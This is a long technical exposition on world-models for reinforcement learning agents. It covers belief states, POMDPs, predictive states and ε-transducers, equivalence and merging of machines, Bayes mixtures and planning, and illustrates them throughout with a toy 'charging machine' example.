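In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes a random environment for AIXI as a probability distribution over deterministic machines, which have no noise tape. To find the probability of a given next percept, one takes all the machines that would have produced the history so far and calculates what share of their total probability belongs to those that produce that percept next. A four-tape machine also becomes deterministic once its noise tape is filled in, so drawing a random noise tape amounts to choosing a deterministic machine at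 random, much as the factory did when it stored its coin tosses in advance.

### Belief states

The agent cannot see the internal state, but if it has a transducer as its hypothesis, it can calculate how probable each state is, given the history. This probability distribution is the belief state. Let b(s) be the probability of state s after the history h. If the agent now takes action a, the joint probability of a percept e and a next state s′ is:

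P(e, s′ | h, a) = Σ b(s) × κ(e, s′ | s, a), where the sum runs over all current states s

This step relies on two facts. First, the kernel depends on the past only through the current state s, so the rest of the history adds no information once s is given. Second, the action gives the agent no new information about s, because the policy chose it using only the history. The second fact would fail if the action came from an expert who could also read a gauge showing something about s that isn't in the history.

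When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule divides the joint probability by the total probability of that percept:

b′(s′) = Σ b(s) × κ(e, s′ | s, a) / ν(e | ha)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all next states s′, so the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the world-model's prediction for e in the step form. An agent that updates its belief state this way therefore computes the step form's predictions as part of each update, without using the full history.

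For the charging machine, one number describes the belief state. Let b be the probability that the cell is charged, so that 1 − b is the probability that it is empty. A WAIT always leaves the lamp dark, so the denominator is 1. A charged cell stays charged, and an empty one charges half the time:

b′ = b + (1 − b)/2 = (1 + b)/2

After a PRESS, b′ = 0 whether or not the lamp lights. If it lights, the cell was charged and has now emptied. If it stays dark, the cell was already empty.

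If b starts at 0, the first three WAITs raise it to 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and after k WAITs it is 1 − 2^(−k). The step form gives the same probability for a lit lamp, because a PRESS lights the lamp exactly when the cell is charged. The table of the five-step run also gives the same values. At step 4, dividing the entries 1/8 and 3/8 by their total of 1/2 gives a belief of 1/4 for empty and 3/4 for charged.

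In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) concluded that remembering only the most probable state is not enough in general, because a good choice also depends on how uncertain the agent is. The most probable state of the cell is "charged" after both two WAITs and ten, but a PRESS fails with probability 1/4 after two and 1/1024 after ten. They call the full belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that has it would learn nothing more about the current state from any further detail of past actions and observations.

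The belief states can serve as the states of a second transducer. For the charging machine, these are the numbers 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. A WAIT moves the machine to the next number, and a PRESS lights the lamp with probability b and returns the machine to 0. Rosas and colleagues prove that the same construction works for every transducer and leaves the world-model unchanged. For the charging machine, the construction replaces two states with infinitely many, so it saves no memory. But an agent can work out the current belief state from its history, whereas it cannot see the cell. Kaelbling and colleagues use this to simplify planning. An agent that is uncertain about the state of its environment can plan as if its belief state, which it knows, were the state.

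### When past observations matter

Under the original rules, an agent could ignore the lamp when it updates its belief, because a PRESS always leaves the cell empty.

A small change in the rules makes the observations matter. Suppose that a PRESS that pays leaves the cell charged half the time, and everything else stays as it was. The update for WAIT is still (1 + b)/2. For PRESS there are now two cases:

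- If the lamp lights, the cell was charged, and it is still charged with probability 1/2, so b′ = 1/2.
- If the lamp stays dark, the cell was empty and still is, so b′ = 0.

Two agents can now take the same actions and end up with different beliefs. Each waits once and presses once, but one sees the lamp light and the other sees it stay dark. The first expects a second PRESS to be rewarded with probability 1/2, while the second knows it will fail. If each waits k times before pressing again, the probability of reward is 1 − 2^(−(k+1)) for the first and 1 − 2^(−k) for the second, so a successful press raises this probability as much as one extra WAIT would.

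Even an uneventful observation can be informative. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. An agent that tries to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, staying in place if a wall blocks it. It starts on one of the three ordinary squares with equal probability.

Suppose the agent goes east. Before it looks, the probabilities that it is on each of the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If it does not see the goal, it cannot be on the third square, and dividing the other probabilities by their sum gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it goes east again and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the far eastern end, although every square it has seen looked the same. If it had started on either of the two western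 squares, it would probably have reached the goal by now.

### Special cases

Several standard kinds of environment are transducers that differ in what their internal state has to hold.

| Kind of environment | What the state holds | A version of the charging machine |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | nothing | every PRESS pays with probability 1/4, whatever came before |
| Fully observed Markov | the last percept | a gauge shows the agent the cell after every step |
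| Partially observed Markov | something that the percepts reveal only in part | the original machine, with its hidden cell |

In a memoryless environment, the probability of each percept depends only on the latest action, so the probability of a run is the product ν(e₁ | a₁) × … × ν(eₙ | aₙ). A transducer for it needs only one state. The agent needs to remember only what helps it learn these probabilities.

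In a fully observed environment, the last percept tells the agent everything about the past that matters for the next one:

ν(eₙ | hₙ₋₁aₙ) = ν(eₙ | eₙ₋₁, aₙ)

The main example is the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that gives the expected reward for each action in each state. The agent always sees the current state. If the charging machine has a gauge, for example, the agent needs to remember only the latest reading.

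A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, has the same parts, but the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The corridor is an example. An agent that treats its last observation as the state fails in many POMDPs. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot in an office building that would do the same thing in all corridors that look alike. Likewise, the last percept from the charging machine is (dark, 0) after one WAIT and after ten, although PRESS has a very different chance of succeeding in each case.

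Definitions of a POMDP differ in when the agent observes the state. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the observation depends on the action and the resulting state. This does not quite fit the charging machine, whose lamp depends on the cell before the PRESS. Kaelbling and colleagues note that adding states converts such a model into theirs. Here it is enough to split "empty" into two states, one for a cell that has just paid out and one for a cell that is empty for any other reason. The lamp then lights whenever a PRESS leads to the "just paid out" state. The machine now has three states instead of two, but its world-model is the same.

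Another difference is that Kaelbling and colleagues update the belief state only from actions and observations. In a world-model, the reward is part of the percept, so it counts as evidence too. If the bulb burned out in the modified charging machine, an agent could still tell from its rewards whether the cell had been charged.

When actions affect neither the percepts nor the states, the agent can only watch and predict, and the transducer reduces to a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for analysing sequences such as recorded speech.

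### The whole history as the state

Every transducer gives a chronological world-model. Conversely, every chronological world-model is given by some transducer, which Rosas and colleagues prove by using a transducer whose internal state stores the full history. Transducers can therefore describe every environment that the signature allows.

Take any chronological world-model ν. Let the set of states be H*, the set of all histories, and let the machine start in the empty history with probability 1. If the machine is in the state h and receives the action a, it outputs the percept e with probability ν(e | ha) and moves to the history that extends h by a and e:

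κ(e, h′ | h, a) = ν(e | ha) if h′ = hae, and 0 otherwise

Now consider the probability of a run e₁…eₙ with actions a₁…aₙ. The formula for transducers sums over all sequences of states, but only one sequence has a probability above 0, since each state must be the record of the run up to that point. The sum therefore reduces to a single product:

ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | h₁a₂) × … × ν(eₙ | hₙ₋₁aₙ) = ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)

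The last equality holds by the chain rule, so the machine produces exactly the world-model ν. For histories with probability 0 under ν, the machine can use any distribution, since it never reaches them.

The proof needs the chronological condition because the kernel must assign each percept a definite probability when only the actions so far are known. The rigged lamp's first percept has no such probability, because it depends on the second action.

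This construction uses far more memory than it needs. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who cannot forget anything. For the charging machine, each step adds one of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible records, which takes three bits to store. After a million steps the state takes three million bits, while the two-state machine still needs only one bit. The number of states grows even faster. There are 8¹⁰ strings of ten records, more than a billion, though the charging machine can produce only a small fraction of them.

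The more serious problem is with learning, since no history occurs twice. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that histories differ in this way from the states of the infinite MDPs that researchers usually study.

Hutter's *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a map that summarises each history by a simpler state. The belief state is one such summary, since it is a function of the history. His *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) also uses a map, which groups many histories together so that states recur. A map that keeps too many distinctions slows learning because the agent rarely sees the same state twice, while one that keeps too few makes the agent confuse situations that require different predictions.

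For the original charging machine, mapping each history to k, the number of WAITs since the last PRESS, gives an MDP. WAIT raises k by 1, and PRESS yields a reward with probability 1 − 2^(−k) and returns k to 0. An agent that does not know these probabilities can estimate them by counting how often a PRESS yields a reward after one WAIT, after two, and so on. The number k has no upper limit, but treating every value above 10 as 10 leaves eleven states and changes the predicted probability of a reward by less than one in a thousand.

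## When different machines are the same hypothesis

The charging machine has now appeared as a two-state transducer, a three-state transducer, a sequence of belief states, a counter of WAITs and a program for a four-tape Turing machine. All five compute the same world-model. Whatever actions an agent takes, each version gives the same probabilities for the percepts, so the agent cannot determine by experiment which one it faces.

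### Moore's experiments

Edward Moore's 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (physicists' term for thought experiments) studied what experiments can reveal about a machine. An experimenter has a deterministic machine with finitely many states and knows all its rules, but not its starting state. The experimenter feeds in a sequence of symbols and tries to work out that state from the outputs. *Finite automata models of quantized systems* describes Moore's work as an attempt to formalise complementarity, the feature of quantum physics that makes it impossible to measure all the properties of certain microscopic systems precisely at once.

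A machine with two cells shows how an ordinary device can behave this way. Its four actions are FILL LEFT, FILL RIGHT, TEST LEFT and TEST RIGHT. Each test lights the lamp if its own cell is charged, and either test empties both cells. TEST LEFT therefore reveals whether the left cell was charged but destroys the evidence about the right one. For any two of the four possible starting states, some experiment tells them apart, but no experiment on a single copy of the machine can identify the starting state in every case.

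No experiment can tell certain other states apart. For example, the two empty states in the three-state charging machine differ only in whether the cell has just given a reward. Starting from either one, a given sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities for the lamp and the reward. Merging the two states produces the two-state machine without changing the world-model.

Whole machines are equivalent in the same sense if they have the same world-model. Rosas and colleagues recommend that anyone building a test environment for an AI agent consider the entire class of machines that the agent could not tell apart, then choose one that suits the purpose. Their results concern which machines the class contains and how small they can be.

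### Predictive states

One member of the class can be built from the world-model alone, without assuming any hidden mechanism. The method is to group histories by what they predict. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same predictive state if, for every number n, all actions a₁…aₙ and all percepts e₁…eₙ:

ν(e₁…eₙ | h, a₁…aₙ) = ν(e₁…eₙ | h′, a₁…aₙ)

Each side is the probability of the next n percepts, given the history and the next n actions. *The Thought-experiment*, a set of teaching notes from Cambridge, introduces a similar idea through a scenario in which students imagine they are a machine reading letters. The strings aabb and abab are equivalent for this machine if no letters that follow could distinguish them.

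Barnett and Crutchfield call these classes causal states, and they call the transducer with these internal states the ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer). It starts in the class of the empty history. When it receives an action a, it outputs each percept e with the probability of e given h and a, where h is any history in the current class. It then moves to the class of the extended history hae.

This move is well defined. If h and h′ agree about all futures, they agree about those that begin with a and e. Dividing by the probability of e, which is the same for both, shows that hae and h′ae agree about everything that follows. The current class, the action and the percept therefore determine the next class, a property called unifilarity.

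For the charging machine, the predictive state is k, the number of WAITs since the last PRESS. Histories with the same k give the same predictions, and histories with different k give different predictions for the very next PRESS. There are therefore infinitely many predictive states, one for each k, although the cell has only two states. The two-state machine is smaller because it is not unifilar. After a WAIT on an empty cell, the lamp is dark whether or not the cell has charged, so an observer who knew the state before the WAIT would not know it afterwards.

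Barnett and Crutchfield give a similar example, a communication channel with two hidden states, A and B. In A, it passes on the bit it receives, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either passes on the bit and stays in B, or flips the bit and returns to A, again with equal probability. After seeing a flipped bit, the observer knows the channel is in A. Each unflipped bit after that leads to a new predictive state, so the channel has infinitely many predictive states.

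A machine with infinitely many states can still carry a finite amount of information in its current state, since most of the states may be rare. Barnett and Crutchfield measure the average information in the current state by its Shannon entropy, in bits. The entropy is about 2.71 bits for their channel, compared with 1 bit for the two hidden states. For the charging machine, it depends on the policy. An agent that chooses between WAIT and PRESS by tossing a fair coin is in predictive state k with probability 2^(−k−1), which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Under the same policy, the cell is charged a third of the time, so the entropy of the cell's state is about 0.92 bits. As the probability of pressing approaches zero, the entropy of k grows without limit.

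### Why predictive models reduce to the same machine

Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its internal state carries no information about future percepts beyond what the history gives. The machine that stores the full history, the belief states and the counter of WAITs are all predictive. The two-state charging machine isn't, because after one WAIT the history gives a PRESS a 1/2 chance of producing a reward, but anyone who could look at the cell would know the result in advance.

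Merging the equivalent states of any predictive model of an environment provably gives the environment's ε-transducer, apart from the names of the states. The ε-transducer is therefore the environment's smallest predictive model. This result extends a theorem of Barnett and Crutchfield about models whose state is a function of the history.

The proof compares a state r of the model with any history h that can lead to it. Once h is known, r adds no information about the future because the model is predictive, and once r is known, h adds none because the model is a transducer. So r and h give the same predictions. All histories that can lead to r therefore give the same predictions and belong to one predictive state. Several states of the model may correspond to the same predictive state, but we can merge them because their predictions are the same. The merging stops when one state is left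 for each predictive state, because any two of these give different predictions for some possible future.

The belief states of the three-state charging machine illustrate the theorem. After a successful PRESS, the agent is certain that the cell has just delivered a reward. After a failed one, it is certain that the cell is empty for some other reason. These different beliefs lead to the same predictions, so they merge into the predictive state k = 0. Agents with different ideas about what is inside the machine would also arrive at the same predictive states if their predictions were perfect. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the ε-transducer shows what an agent can learn about an environment through a given interface.

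### Predictive state representations

Michael Littman and Richard Sutton brought a related idea into reinforcement learning in 2001. Their predictive state representation (PSR) describes the current state entirely by predictions for possible future experiments, called tests. A test consists of some actions and the percepts that might follow them, and its prediction is the probability of those percepts if the agent takes those actions. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) stresses that the actions in a test are interventions, as they are in a world-model.

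It would be impossible to store a prediction for every test, but a few "core tests" may determine all the others. Two are enough for the charging machine. If the cell is charged with probability b, PRESS lights the lamp with probability b and leaves it dark with probability 1 − b. The prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of these two numbers. For example, the probability that the lamp lights when the agent waits once and then presses is:

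(1 + b)/2 = 1 × b + 1/2 × (1 − b)

The weights are the chances of success from a charged cell and from an empty cell. Each of the infinitely many predictive states is then a different pair of values for the same two predictions, such as (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (3/4, 1/4).

Littman and Sutton proved that an environment never needs more core tests than it has hidden states, as *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) reports. *Predictive State Representations* (2012), which Singh, James and Rudary first presented in 2004, identifies the exact number needed. It is the rank of an infinite table with a row for every history, a column for every test and the predictions as entries. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. It can be finite even when no POMDP with finitely many states describes the environment, so PSRs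 with finitely many core tests cover more environments than finite POMDPs do.

### Merging states, and where it stops

The standard way to simplify a machine is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. Two states may share a class if, for every action, they give the same probability to each combination of a percept and a next class. This reduces the three-state charging machine to two states, and the machine that stores the full history to the counter k.

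The test for equivalent states must compare the probability of each combination of percept and next class. The written definition in Rosas and colleagues compares the probabilities of percepts and next classes separately, which is not enough if the two are correlated. With the faulty lamp of the previous section, pressing a charged machine leads to "light, now empty" or "dark, still charged" with equal probability. A state that leads instead to "light, still charged" or "dark, now empty", also with equal probability, has the same separate probabilities, but only the second state can light the lamp twice in a row.

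Merging does not always find the smallest machine. Suppose the charging machine tosses a coin in advance to decide whether its next WAIT will succeed, and stores the result. It has three states: charged, empty with a success stored, and empty with a failure stored. None of them can merge, because a WAIT followed by a PRESS always lights the lamp if a success is stored and never does if a failure is stored. But the agent cannot see the stored result, and whenever the cell is empty, both results are equally likely given the history, so the two-state machine gives exactly the same world-model.

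Rosas and colleagues identify another obstacle. The predictions from one state may be a weighted sum of the predictions from several others, even though no two states make the same predictions. The machine with two cells is an example:

| Charged cells | TEST LEFT lights the lamp | TEST RIGHT lights the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, the entry for "both" equals "left" plus "right" minus "neither". The same is true of the probability of any longer run, because the first test empties both cells, so no run can reveal the original state of both. All four rows differ, so no two states can be merged. No other ordinary transducer with three states can make the same predictions either. Its predictions would be averages of its hidden states' predictions, and an average of probabilities can be 1 for both tests only if some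 hidden state gives 1 for both. The same reasoning applies to the other three rows, so there must be at least four hidden states.

A generalised transducer avoids this limit by allowing negative weights. It can describe the machine with three states, "neither", "left" and "right", and represent two charged cells by giving these states the weights −1, 1 and 1, which still add up to 1. The probability that the lamp lights is then 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 for TEST LEFT and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for TEST RIGHT, as it should be.

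The disadvantage is that no one can sample a state with a probability of −1. The percepts still have ordinary probabilities, so a simulation can draw them one by one and update the weights. But it cannot produce a sequence of hidden states that explains the percepts, which is why Rosas and colleagues consider the model hard to interpret.

A machine's "canonical dimension" reveals this kind of redundancy. Each run has a list of its probabilities from every possible starting state, and the canonical dimension is the largest number of these lists that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The machine with two cells has four states but a canonical dimension of three. Whenever the dimension is lower than the number of states, a generalised transducer can produce the same behaviour with fewer states.

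They also state that if a transducer's canonical dimension equals its number of states, no ordinary transducer with fewer states gives the same world-model. The charging machine with stored tosses is a counterexample, because it has three states and a canonical dimension of three, yet the two-state machine gives the same world-model. The theorem does hold if the smaller machine must match the larger one from every starting distribution, including one in which a success is certain to be stored. They know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary transducer for a world-model.

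The smallest machine may be unsuitable for some purposes. For example, an investigator looking for the cause of a bad outcome might want to run a machine backwards, from each state to the one before it. Rosas and colleagues prove that this works only if the probabilities for the earlier state, given the later one, don't depend on any action except the one taken between them. The two-state charging machine fails this condition. If a WAIT leaves the cell charged, the probability that it was already charged before that WAIT is 0 for the first WAIT after a PRESS, 2/3 for the second and 6/7 for the third.

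### The card deck

Rosas and colleagues illustrate the savings with a robot that handles a deck of cards. At each step, it sees the colour of the top card and either moves that card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. One machine stores the exact order of the cards. They give the number of orders as 13!, which is correct for thirteen cards, but a full deck has 52!, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. They propose a much smaller machine that stores only how many red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle. They estimate that it needs about 13² states.

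These counts are enough to predict the next colour only during the first pass through the deck. Each card goes to the bottom, so the first card returns after 52 moves. From then on, a robot needs to remember the order of the colours, not just the counts, to predict the next one.

An example with two red cards and two black ones shows the difference. Suppose the robot has seen either red then black, or black then red. The counts are the same, and in both cases the third card is red with probability 1/2. But if the robot keeps moving cards, the fifth card it sees will be the first one again, which is red in one case and black in the other. A predictive state covers every future sequence of actions, so the two histories belong to different predictive states.

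The ε-transducer must therefore store the order of the colours. With four cards it has eleven states. In five, the robot does not yet know the full order (it has seen nothing, red, black, red-black or black-red). The other six are the possible orders once it does. There are only nine pairs of counts, so counting colours loses information. For a full deck, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁵ predictive states, compared with 729 pairs of counts. 10¹⁵ is still far fewer than 8 × 10⁶⁷, but the reduction is much smaller than the example implies. Counts would be enough if the robot laid each card aside until the next shuffle.

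### Splitting a machine into modules

A machine can also be easier to handle if it consists of smaller parts. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) studies transducers whose outputs feed into other transducers. For example, one module might turn the agent's actions into signals, and a second might read both the actions and the signals. The state of the whole machine is then a pair of module states, and the probability of each joint step is the product of the modules' probabilities. Two modules with 100 states each form a machine with 10,000 states, but a simulation can update each module separately.

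Finding the modules in a machine that is already complete is harder. For this, Boyd and colleagues define intransducibility, which measures how much information the past adds about a module's future states and outputs once the module's present state and future inputs are known. It is zero if the proposed module is a transducer driven by those inputs. Their algorithm looks for the smallest group of signals and hidden states that has zero intransducibility and leaves a valid machine when removed. It removes that group as a module and repeats the search on the rest.

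Their example is an imaginary solar-powered rover on Mars. Its camera images depend on the motor commands only through its position, so they split navigation into its own module first. Battery and temperature have to stay together because the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature and the heater depends on the battery. The weather is a separate module because the rover can't affect it. A designer can then simulate navigation alone to train the rover to drive on a clear day, and leave navigation out for a night when the rover is parked and must keep warm.

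If the hidden states are unknown, Boyd and colleagues use a measure called acausality, which is the amount of information that past outputs give about future inputs once the past inputs are known. An observer can use it to check the chronological condition, but only if the inputs do not react to the outputs. The earlier agent whose next action depends on whether its press lit the lamp would make the charging machine appear acausal. The method therefore applies only to networks without feedback, whereas an agent normally responds to what it observes.

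Boyd and colleagues also prove that joining the ε-transducers of two modules gives the ε-transducer of the whole, so predictive states can be split into parts as well. They acknowledge that both measures require probabilities over long histories, which may be impractical to compute, and that a machine may split in more than one way. They have not yet tried the method on trained models.

### What evidence can and cannot change

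Machines with the same world-model give every history the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between their own probabilities.

For example, an agent might start with probability 0.5 for the two-state charging machine, 0.2 for the version with stored tosses and 0.3 for a machine with a dead cell. It waits once and presses, and the lamp stays dark. The posteriors are now about 0.38, 0.15 and 0.46. The two working machines' total probability has fallen from 0.7 to 0.54, but the ratio between them is still 5 to 2, as it would be after any other history.

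That ratio comes entirely from the prior. A prior over machines may favour some of the machines that compute a function over others, for instance because their programs are shorter, and the function's prior is the sum of the priors of all the machines that compute it. The ratio doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses, because machines with the same world-model give every policy the same expected reward. It could matter if someone fitted a gauge that showed the stored toss, because the agent would then receive a new kind of observation and the two machines would no longer compute the same function.

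## Scoring hypotheses against the same record

When two world-models are different functions, some runs are more probable under one than under the other, and an agent can use this difference in probability as evidence. This is possible because world-models share a signature, so given the same actions, each one distributes a total probability of 1 over the same possible sequences of percepts.

Suppose an agent has either a charging machine or a coin machine, which has no cell. Each PRESS of the coin machine gives (light, 1) with probability 1/2, whatever came before, and a WAIT never pays. The agent chooses WAIT, PRESS, PRESS, WAIT, WAIT, PRESS. Both machines leave the lamp dark during a WAIT, so only the three presses matter. They have eight possible results:

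| Lamp at the three presses | Charging machine | Coin machine |
|---|---|---|
| light, dark, light | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| light, dark, dark | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| dark, dark, light | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| dark, dark, dark | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| each of the four results with a light at the second press | 0 | 1/8 |

If the machine is a charging machine, the second press must fail because it comes straight after another press. The results in which it fails therefore get more probability.

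Suppose the lamp shows light, dark, light. This result is three times as probable under the charging machine as under the coin machine. A light at the second press would have ruled out the charging machine. Aslanides describes Bayesian learning as a generalisation of Karl Popper's view of science as conjecture and refutation, with refutation as the case where the observation had probability 0 under a hypothesis.

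This works only if the hypotheses describe the same percepts. Suppose a third hypothesis also predicted the light's shade, giving ten shades equal probability. Its probability for the lamp being lit in any particular shade would be ten times smaller than the others' probability for the lamp being lit, even if it agreed with them about when the lamp lights. To compare it with them, the agent would first have to add up its probabilities over the ten shades.

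### Why the policy cancels

As in the example of the dead and working cells, the posterior does not depend on the policy that chose the actions. The general proof starts from the joint probability of the actions and percepts, which Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls a history distribution. For a world-model ν, a policy π and a history h of n steps, it is:

ν^π(h) = π(a₁) × ν(e₁ | a₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ₋₁) × ν(eₙ | hₙ₋₁aₙ)

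Collecting the policy's factors into one number, C, gives:

ν^π(h) = C × ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ), where C = π(a₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ₋₁)

Now let w(ν) be the prior of ν. In Bayes' rule, C multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. With a sum over every world-model ρ in the model class M, the posterior is:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) / Σ w(ρ) × ρ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) adds the condition that the policy gives every action in the history a probability above 0. Otherwise C is 0 and the fraction is undefined.

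The cancellation holds even if the policy reacts to the lamp. Suppose the agent presses with probability 0.9 after a light and 0.3 at all other times. For the six actions above, C is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.028. This reduces the probability of the history to about 0.0104 for the charging machine and 0.0035 for the coin machine, but the ratio is still 3. The ratio would also stay the same if the agent had planned to stop after its second success, because that decision depends only on the history. The policy affects which history the agent obtains, but doesn't change how strongly a given history supports one hypothesis over another.

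### The two machines compared

Suppose the agent's prior is 1/3 for the charging machine and 2/3 for the coin machine. Its record is WAIT, PRESS (light); PRESS (dark); WAIT, WAIT, PRESS (light).

| | Prior | Probability of the record | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging machine | 1/3 | 1/2 × 1 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/5 |
| Coin machine | 2/3 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 1/12 | 2/5 |

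The products add up to 5/24, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. The agent can also update after each step to see which steps changed the odds. The waits don't change them, and neither does the first press, because it had a 1/2 chance of success on both machines. The failed press doubles the odds of the charging machine from 1:2 to 1:1, and the final success raises them to 3:2, so the failure is stronger evidence for the charging machine than either success.

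### The Bayes mixture

With posteriors of 3/5 and 2/5, the agent still needs a single prediction for its next percept. It can average the predictions of the two machines, weighted by their posteriors. If it presses now, the charging machine cannot pay, and the coin machine pays with probability 1/2:

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5

If it waits twice first, the posteriors stay the same during the waits, and the probability that the press pays is:

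3/5 × 3/4 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 13/20

This average is the Bayes mixture, written ξ (xi). In the step form, the weights are the posteriors:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | ha)

In the sequence form, the weights are the priors:

ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)

These are two ways of writing the same function. The mixture gives the six-step record a probability of 5/24, as found above. Adding two more waits and a successful press brings the probability of the run to 1/3 × 9/32 + 2/3 × 1/16 = 13/96. Dividing 13/96 by 5/24 gives 13/20 again. Using the priors in the step form would ignore what the agent has learned and wrongly give 7/12 instead of 13/20 for the press after two waits.

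The mixture is itself a world-model. Veness and colleagues prove this by checking the chronological condition. They sum the mixture's probabilities over the last percept, eₙ, and exchange the order of the two sums:

Σ ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(ν) × [Σ ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)]

The outer sum on the right runs over world-models, and the inner sum runs over the last percept. Each ν is chronological, so the inner sum equals ν(e₁…eₙ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₙ₋₁). The right side is therefore Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₙ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₙ₋₁), which is ξ(e₁…eₙ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₙ₋₁), as the condition requires. The probabilities are never negative, and the mixture's total probability is 1 because the priors add up to 1.

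One can also treat the mixture as a single transducer that picks a machine at random, using the priors, and runs it without revealing which one it picked. The machine's identity is a part of the transducer's internal state that never changes, and the posterior is the agent's belief state about that identity.

A mixture can need more memory than any of its parts. Take two memoryless machines with equal priors, one that pays on 1/4 of presses and one that pays on 3/4. Under the mixture, the first press has a 1/2 chance of paying. If it pays, the posterior of the second machine rises to 3/4, and the next press has a 5/8 chance. The mixture's predictions depend on past results, so it has the general signature but is not memoryless, even though both machines are.

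Before an experiment, the agent should expect its belief in a hypothesis to stay the same on average. In the six-step example, the mixture gives probability 1/3 to a light at the second press, which would reduce the charging machine's posterior to 0. It gives probability 5/12 to results that would raise the posterior to 3/5, and 1/4 to results that would leave it at 1/3. The average is 5/12 × 3/5 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/3, which equals the prior. This property makes the posterior a martingale. Leike uses it to show that each posterior converges to a limit, though the limit need not be 0 or 1.

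### Value and planning

To choose actions, the agent needs to know how much reward each policy can be expected to earn. The value of a policy π in a world-model ν after a history h, written V_ν^π(h), is the expected sum of future rewards if π chooses the actions and ν supplies the percepts. With a fixed number of steps left, one can calculate it by working backwards from the end:

V_ν^π(h) = Σ π(a | h) × Σ ν(e | ha) × (r + V_ν^π(hae))

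The first sum runs over actions and the second over percepts. The number r is the reward in e, and the value is 0 when no steps remain. To find the best policy, the agent replaces the average over actions with a maximum. If the interaction never ends, the sum of rewards may be infinite, so Leike gives later rewards smaller weights, and the weights have a finite sum.

Since the mixture is a world-model, the same formula applies to it. The result is the posterior-weighted average of the policy's values in the individual world-models:

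V_ξ^π(h) = Σ w(ν | h) × V_ν^π(h)

Suppose three steps remain after the six-step record. The table compares three policies:

| Policy for the last three steps | Charging machine | Coin machine | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT, WAIT, PRESS | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/20 |
| PRESS, PRESS, PRESS | 0 | 3/2 | 3/5 |
| PRESS, then PRESS twice more if the lamp lights, otherwise WAIT and PRESS | 1/2 | 5/4 | 4/5 |

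Each policy is the best one for a different column. An agent that plans with the single most probable model, the charging machine, waits twice and then presses. An agent that plans with the mixture presses at once, although that press will fail if the most probable model is right. If the lamp lights, the agent knows it has a coin machine and can press at every remaining step. If the lamp stays dark, the agent has lost one step and can still wait and press. Veness and colleagues point out that an agent planning with a mixture takes such information-gathering actions whenever the expected gain in reward justifies them.

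The agent would do better still if it knew which machine it had. It would then expect 3/4 from a charging machine or 3/2 from a coin machine, an average of 21/20 under its current posteriors. The mixture's best policy falls short of this by 1/4 because the agent doesn't know which machine it has. Leike proves that this shortfall can be zero but never negative. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, puts this loosely as a mixture never being able to increase performance.

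AIXI plans with a mixture over all computable environments. Genewein and colleagues explain that it is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over these environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

Cohen and colleagues' agent instead plans with a most probable world-model, which it chooses at the start of each episode (a fixed number of steps) and keeps until the episode ends. Planning with one model gives an agent no reason to test whether another is true, so this agent needs a separate rule for exploration. It sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for an episode. The probability of this is proportional to the information the agent expects to gain, capped at 1.

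A cruder method is to use the simplest model that the record has not refuted, however improbable the record is under it. This can fail badly when chance is involved. Suppose an agent has a charging machine but considers the coin machine simpler. It presses at every step, the cell never charges and the lamp never lights. Under the coin machine, n dark lamps in a row have probability 2^(−n), which is never 0, so the record never refutes that model and the agent presses forever without reward. An agent that chose the most probable model, starting with priors of 1/3 for the charging machine and 2/3 for the coin machine, would switch after two dark lamps, when the odds reach 2:1 for the charging machine.

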